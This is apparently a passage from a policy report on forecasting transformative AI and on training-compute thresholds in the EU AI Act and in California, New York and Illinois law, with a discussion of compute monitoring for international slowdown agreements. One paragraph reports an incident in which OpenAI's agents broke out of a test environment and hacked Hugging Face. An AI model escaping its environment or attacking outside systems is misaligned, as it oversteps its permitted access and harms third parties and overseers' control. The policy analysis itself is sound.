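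Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's model for using single values for the growth of efficiency and the fall in prices. A range of values would have produced a wider spread of dates. With single values, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

Measurements have also begun to replace guesses about the horizon. By February 2026, according to Alexander, the longest tasks that models could usually complete in METR's tests were approaching a day of human work. He considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. However, the length of a task that a model can complete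 differs from the time it needs for feedback in training. Reasoning models learn to carry out long tasks after pretraining to predict the next token, so learning such tasks may not require the enormous training run that the long-horizon anchor implies.

### Does the brain set a limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the approach was mistaken. In the version given in *Hans Moravec*, he asks why the brain's processing power should equal the power a computer needs for general intelligence. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that a machine as intelligent as a person must use 20 watts, or that engineers would have such a machine once they could supply 20 watts. A computer and a brain may need very different amounts of electricity to do the same thinking, and the amounts of computation they need may differ just as much.

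*Bio Anchors*, another page of the same wiki, adds Yudkowsky's argument about training. He thought the computation needed must lie between that of a childhood, in which an already intelligent brain learns as much as it can from its data, and that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance. Using Carlsmith's central estimate for a lifetime, the range is 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, too wide to produce a useful date. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, probably well before 2050.

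In a follow-up to his summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. He argued that it matters less which anchor is right if developers can eventually afford even the most extreme amounts of computing power in the report. He expected them to reach some of those amounts this century, which would strongly suggest that transformative AI was feasible by then.

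Yudkowsky's comparison with watts is a good argument against using the brain as a minimum, since a better method could need much less computation. It is a weaker argument against an upper bound, because evolution produced human intelligence and a search on the same scale might do so again, even if engineers understood very little about minds. But the evolution anchor counts only the computation inside nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that developers would also have to simulate an environment for the evolving animals, which could take far more computation than storing text or running a simple video game. If so, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a safe upper bound.

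Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, though only partly for the reason he gave. Alexander finds that by early 2026 no new approach had replaced training large neural networks, and that progress had remained fairly smooth. He treats the introduction of reasoning models in 2024 as a smaller change. He may understate that change, since o3 far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, but developers built reasoning models on top of large pretrained ones.

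If effective compute, measured by the methods of 2020, has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since GPT-3, then in late 2024 the leading models passed one of Cotra's lower anchors, the adjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁸ FLOP. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution immediately followed, but this doesn't refute her report, which gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. At the same rate, models would reach about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026 and the short-horizon median of 10³² by early 2029.

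Karnofsky's bound has not been proved wrong, but it hardly could have been by 2026, because it covers the rest of the century. It supports taking transformative AI seriously as a possibility within that time, but it is much less useful in choosing between preparing for 2030 and preparing for 2050. Yearly growth in efficiency has mattered more for that choice than any estimate of the brain's computing power.

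## Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute to decide which developers must test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have a law that sets a compute threshold, the level of training compute above which such duties apply.

### Two lines, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

The European Union chose the lower figure, 10²⁵ FLOP. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The notice is due within two weeks, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

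President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold had to tell the government about planned training runs, report how they protected model parameters from theft, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold that September in Senate Bill 53.

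Under SB 53, a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier model". According to the National Law Review, its developer must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

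The definition in New York's RAISE Act originally included a minimum training cost of $100 million. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that New York switched to California's wording in March 2026 and that the Illinois law matches it. All three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

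| Law | Line | What it triggers | Compute it counts | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | All work to improve the model before release, including synthetic data | European Commission |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Notice, security of parameters, sharing of test results | Pretraining and later training, but not synthetic data | No longer in force |
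| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework from large developers | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | As in California | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | As in California | Legislature |

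An Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used in the early 2020s, can perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) a week. Ten thousand of them at full speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just over five weeks and 10²⁶ in about a year. Real runs take longer because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Even a very large model can fall below the higher threshold. Suppose Kimi K3 was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Since K3 has 104 billion active parameters, pretraining would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

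The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and the Act lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covers. According to a State Assembly bill analysis, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature.

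*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, from the California Department of Technology, quotes the criteria that the law sets for the department's report. The department must consider whether developers can know before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does well on all three, so the department would find it hard to recommend a different measure.

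### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate compute before training and other companies can verify it. A developer who plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens can work out months in advance that pretraining will take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but nobody can test the model for dangerous abilities until it exists. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total without learning the developer's commercial secrets.

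A developer could avoid the duties by using less compute, but unless its methods also improve, the model will usually be weaker and less dangerous. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude guide to what a model can do and an even cruder guide to the harm it might cause. They therefore want a compute threshold to serve as a first filter. A company that crosses it should notify the regulator and examine the model, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Precautions that prove unnecessary can then end.

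SB 53 fits this description fairly well, because it mainly requires companies to disclose information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. If such a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the regulator may not know there is anything to examine.

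Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute, because scaling laws described pretraining and fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. Their highest figure for fine-tuning, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. They acknowledged that improvements after pretraining could help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The EU and California count later training too, which now looks like the better choice because reinforcement learning has come to use much more compute.

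### Compute that the total misses

In an article written with policy researchers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that a simple total of compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, partly because some operations add much more capability than others. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. The same amount of extra pretraining would have made hardly any difference.

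*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o. Adding a tenth gives about 4.2 × 10²⁵ for o1, so both models are above the European threshold and well below the American one. Some of o1's advantage also comes from reasoning longer before it answers, which takes compute each time someone uses the model. Training thresholds don't include that compute.

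When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The faster growth can't last long, but if reasoning training starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal. Total training compute would include the increase, but every operation would still count equally.

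*Distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher", creates a different problem because the rules usually count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have a student trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Modern students may need a larger share of their teacher's compute.

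New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. California's definition partly closes this gap for large companies, because a developer that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer. A company that distils someone else's downloadable model might not be covered.

Developers also use compute to prepare training material. Writing synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4, mostly with a stronger model, took about a quarter of its pretraining compute budget. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. Existing rules also don't count the compute used to train *reward models*, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. These omissions matter less than distillation, because adding a quarter to the total changes a model's legal status only if it was already close to the threshold.

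A model's usefulness also depends on the tools it can use after training, which no measure of training compute would capture. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a model access to files and programs, which makes it much more useful for programming without further training.

Epoch AI still sees a role for compute thresholds, because compute is roughly known in advance, comparable between companies, and likely to remain highest for the most capable models. Legislators could account for better pretraining methods by updating the threshold periodically, but Epoch AI doubts that updates will be enough now that the training process itself keeps changing. It wants better compute measures alongside tests of what models can do.

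### How many models each line will catch

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and two had taken more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models in total | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models in total | 45 to 148 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models each year | 6 to 35 |

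They first projected that the world's compute for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in recent years. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

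A fixed compute threshold covers more new models every year because more companies can afford to train models that exceed it. If the threshold is instead tied to the largest training run, it rises as that run grows and covers a fairly steady number of new models. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI forecast that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030, and objects that legislators meant to regulate only a handful.

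The number of models above a compute threshold is only a rough guide to the number that are regulated. The EU doesn't regulate a model that a company offers only in China, but its rules may also apply to companies that modify somebody else's model. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. It also relies heavily on outside estimates of training compute, because companies seldom publish the real figures.

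### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in his article on loss limits that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, said that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute. He attributed recent gains largely to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

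According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so we can compare it directly with California's threshold. A model can be among the best in the world without meeting SB 53's definition of a "frontier model".

Anthropic may still be subject to the law. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most models, not all, and he thinks the company's strongest, Mythos and Fable, probably took more compute. If any model exceeded the threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for models that exceed the threshold themselves. A developer with equally efficient methods whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

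McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ line for the law's failure to cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Compute may not have been the only reason, because the duty to report also depends on how serious an incident is. Lowering the compute line alone would not require companies to report less serious incidents.

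### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, what took 10²⁶ FLOP takes a sixth of that after one year and a thirty-sixth after two:

10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The sixfold figure is uncertain, so the table also shows results for a slower and a faster rate. The last column shows the time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to match what 10²⁶ FLOP can do at the start.

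| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |

At the sixfold rate, a model as capable as one trained at California's threshold today could be trained with less compute than the European threshold in a little over a year. Some efficiency gains are larger for large training runs, so a small developer might have to wait longer. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the new methods, which companies often keep secret.

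### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which he considered reasonable. He believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than they do, so it would have more models between the current and proposed thresholds.

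David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much. With the lower cutoff, rules meant for those models would also apply to smaller companies with less capable ones. Large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily, so the rules might protect Anthropic and its main rivals from competition.

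His figure of 10²⁷ may be right for some companies' largest models, but Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison. If some frontier models are trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ would spare more small developers but would also miss some of the models the rules are meant to cover.

Sacks has better evidence for his worry about cost. A university in Abu Dhabi used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain the 32B model in its K2-Horizon family, and a run only 2.4 times as large would cross 10²⁵. But legislators can spare such developers the most demanding duties by keeping a revenue test like California's $500 million. Anthropic's recommendation is for large developers, so Sacks's objection applies mainly if the lower threshold also imposes duties on everyone else.

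### Agreements that depend on counting compute

The same disclosure matters for proposed international agreements to slow AI development, many of which rely on monitoring large groups of chips. The LessWrong user backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which countries would openly share improvements in algorithms. This would be safe only if inspectors were watching every group of chips large enough to use those improvements dangerously. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners assumed, inspectors would have to watch more groups of chips, and a dangerous one would be easier to build in secret.

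In the earlier example, ten thousand A100s need a year at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. If sixfold annual gains reduced the requirement to 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, the same chips could finish in about ten days, or fewer than 300 of them could do it in a year. Three hundred chips would be much harder for inspectors to find than ten thousand. A secret project would also need compute for experiments, which a count of the final run leaves out.

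Nesov is less alarmed, because what matters is the compute needed for the most dangerous abilities, and the most capable models may need more compute than the ones Anthropic described. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that new methods have since made training three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. However, this estimate covers only the present. Under Plan A, everyone would also have access to the next improvement, and another commenter concludes that a pause could not last as long as its planners hoped.

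Inspectors can also measure all the compute a company uses instead of the size of each training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record every job on their chips and classify it, for example as capabilities research or serving customers. In the paper's example, an agreement cuts the share of compute for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. A company couldn't get around such a limit by splitting one large run into ten small ones.

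Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not be reliable enough against companies that try to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. This would help verify a slowdown among known companies, but it could not find undeclared chips. More efficient algorithms would also let companies progress faster with the 20% they may still use.

### A moving line, capability tests or the size of the company

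Legislators who want to keep a compute threshold up to date have to decide whether to lower or raise it. To keep covering models of the same ability, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall sixfold a year, to 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. To keep covering only the models nearest the frontier, it would have to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. If that compute grew fourfold a year, the threshold would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years, more than 500 times as high as the lowered one.

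Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous when better models appear, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the main worry is that the newest models will have unprecedented abilities, keeping the threshold near the frontier makes more sense. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may have good reason to raise a threshold if models above it turn out safer than expected, or if society becomes better prepared for attacks.

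A threshold that falls over time soon becomes impractical. After three years of falling sixfold a year, it would be below 5 × 10²³ FLOP, not much more than it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. Many small developers would have to comply, and regulators would have to deal with far more models than Kumar and Manning forecast for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Capability tests avoid this by measuring what a model can do. The EU already uses capability in part, since a developer whose model exceeds its compute threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Developers of two equally capable models would then have the same duties, even if one model took ten times as much compute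 to train.

Such tests take time and money, however, and come too late to decide whether a company should notify the government before training begins. Their results also depend on the testers, since a team that gives the model good tools and plenty of time may discover abilities that a quicker test misses. If testing were required only for models above the compute threshold, an efficient model below it could avoid being tested.

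Rules based on the company don't require anyone to count the compute behind each model. One example is a proposed California ballot measure, described by the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies". They would have to be large and also control AI systems above a capability threshold set by the commission. The tests of size in the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the text of the measure, include:

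- a market value above $10 billion, much of it from AI
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP
- more than 500 employees working on AI

The test for capital raised would catch a company that has raised $2 billion but sells nothing yet, which a revenue test would miss. Research spending also covers distillation, reward models and experiments that don't belong to any one training run. But as methods improve, a small company can train or distil a dangerous model, and tests of company size would miss it. These tests work best for duties that only a large company can reasonably perform, such as maintaining a permanent safety team.

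California may come to depend less on any single threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes November 2026 recommendations for basic standards that all AI companies would have to meet, independent testing throughout development, and state authority to shut down a model in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on whether to change it.
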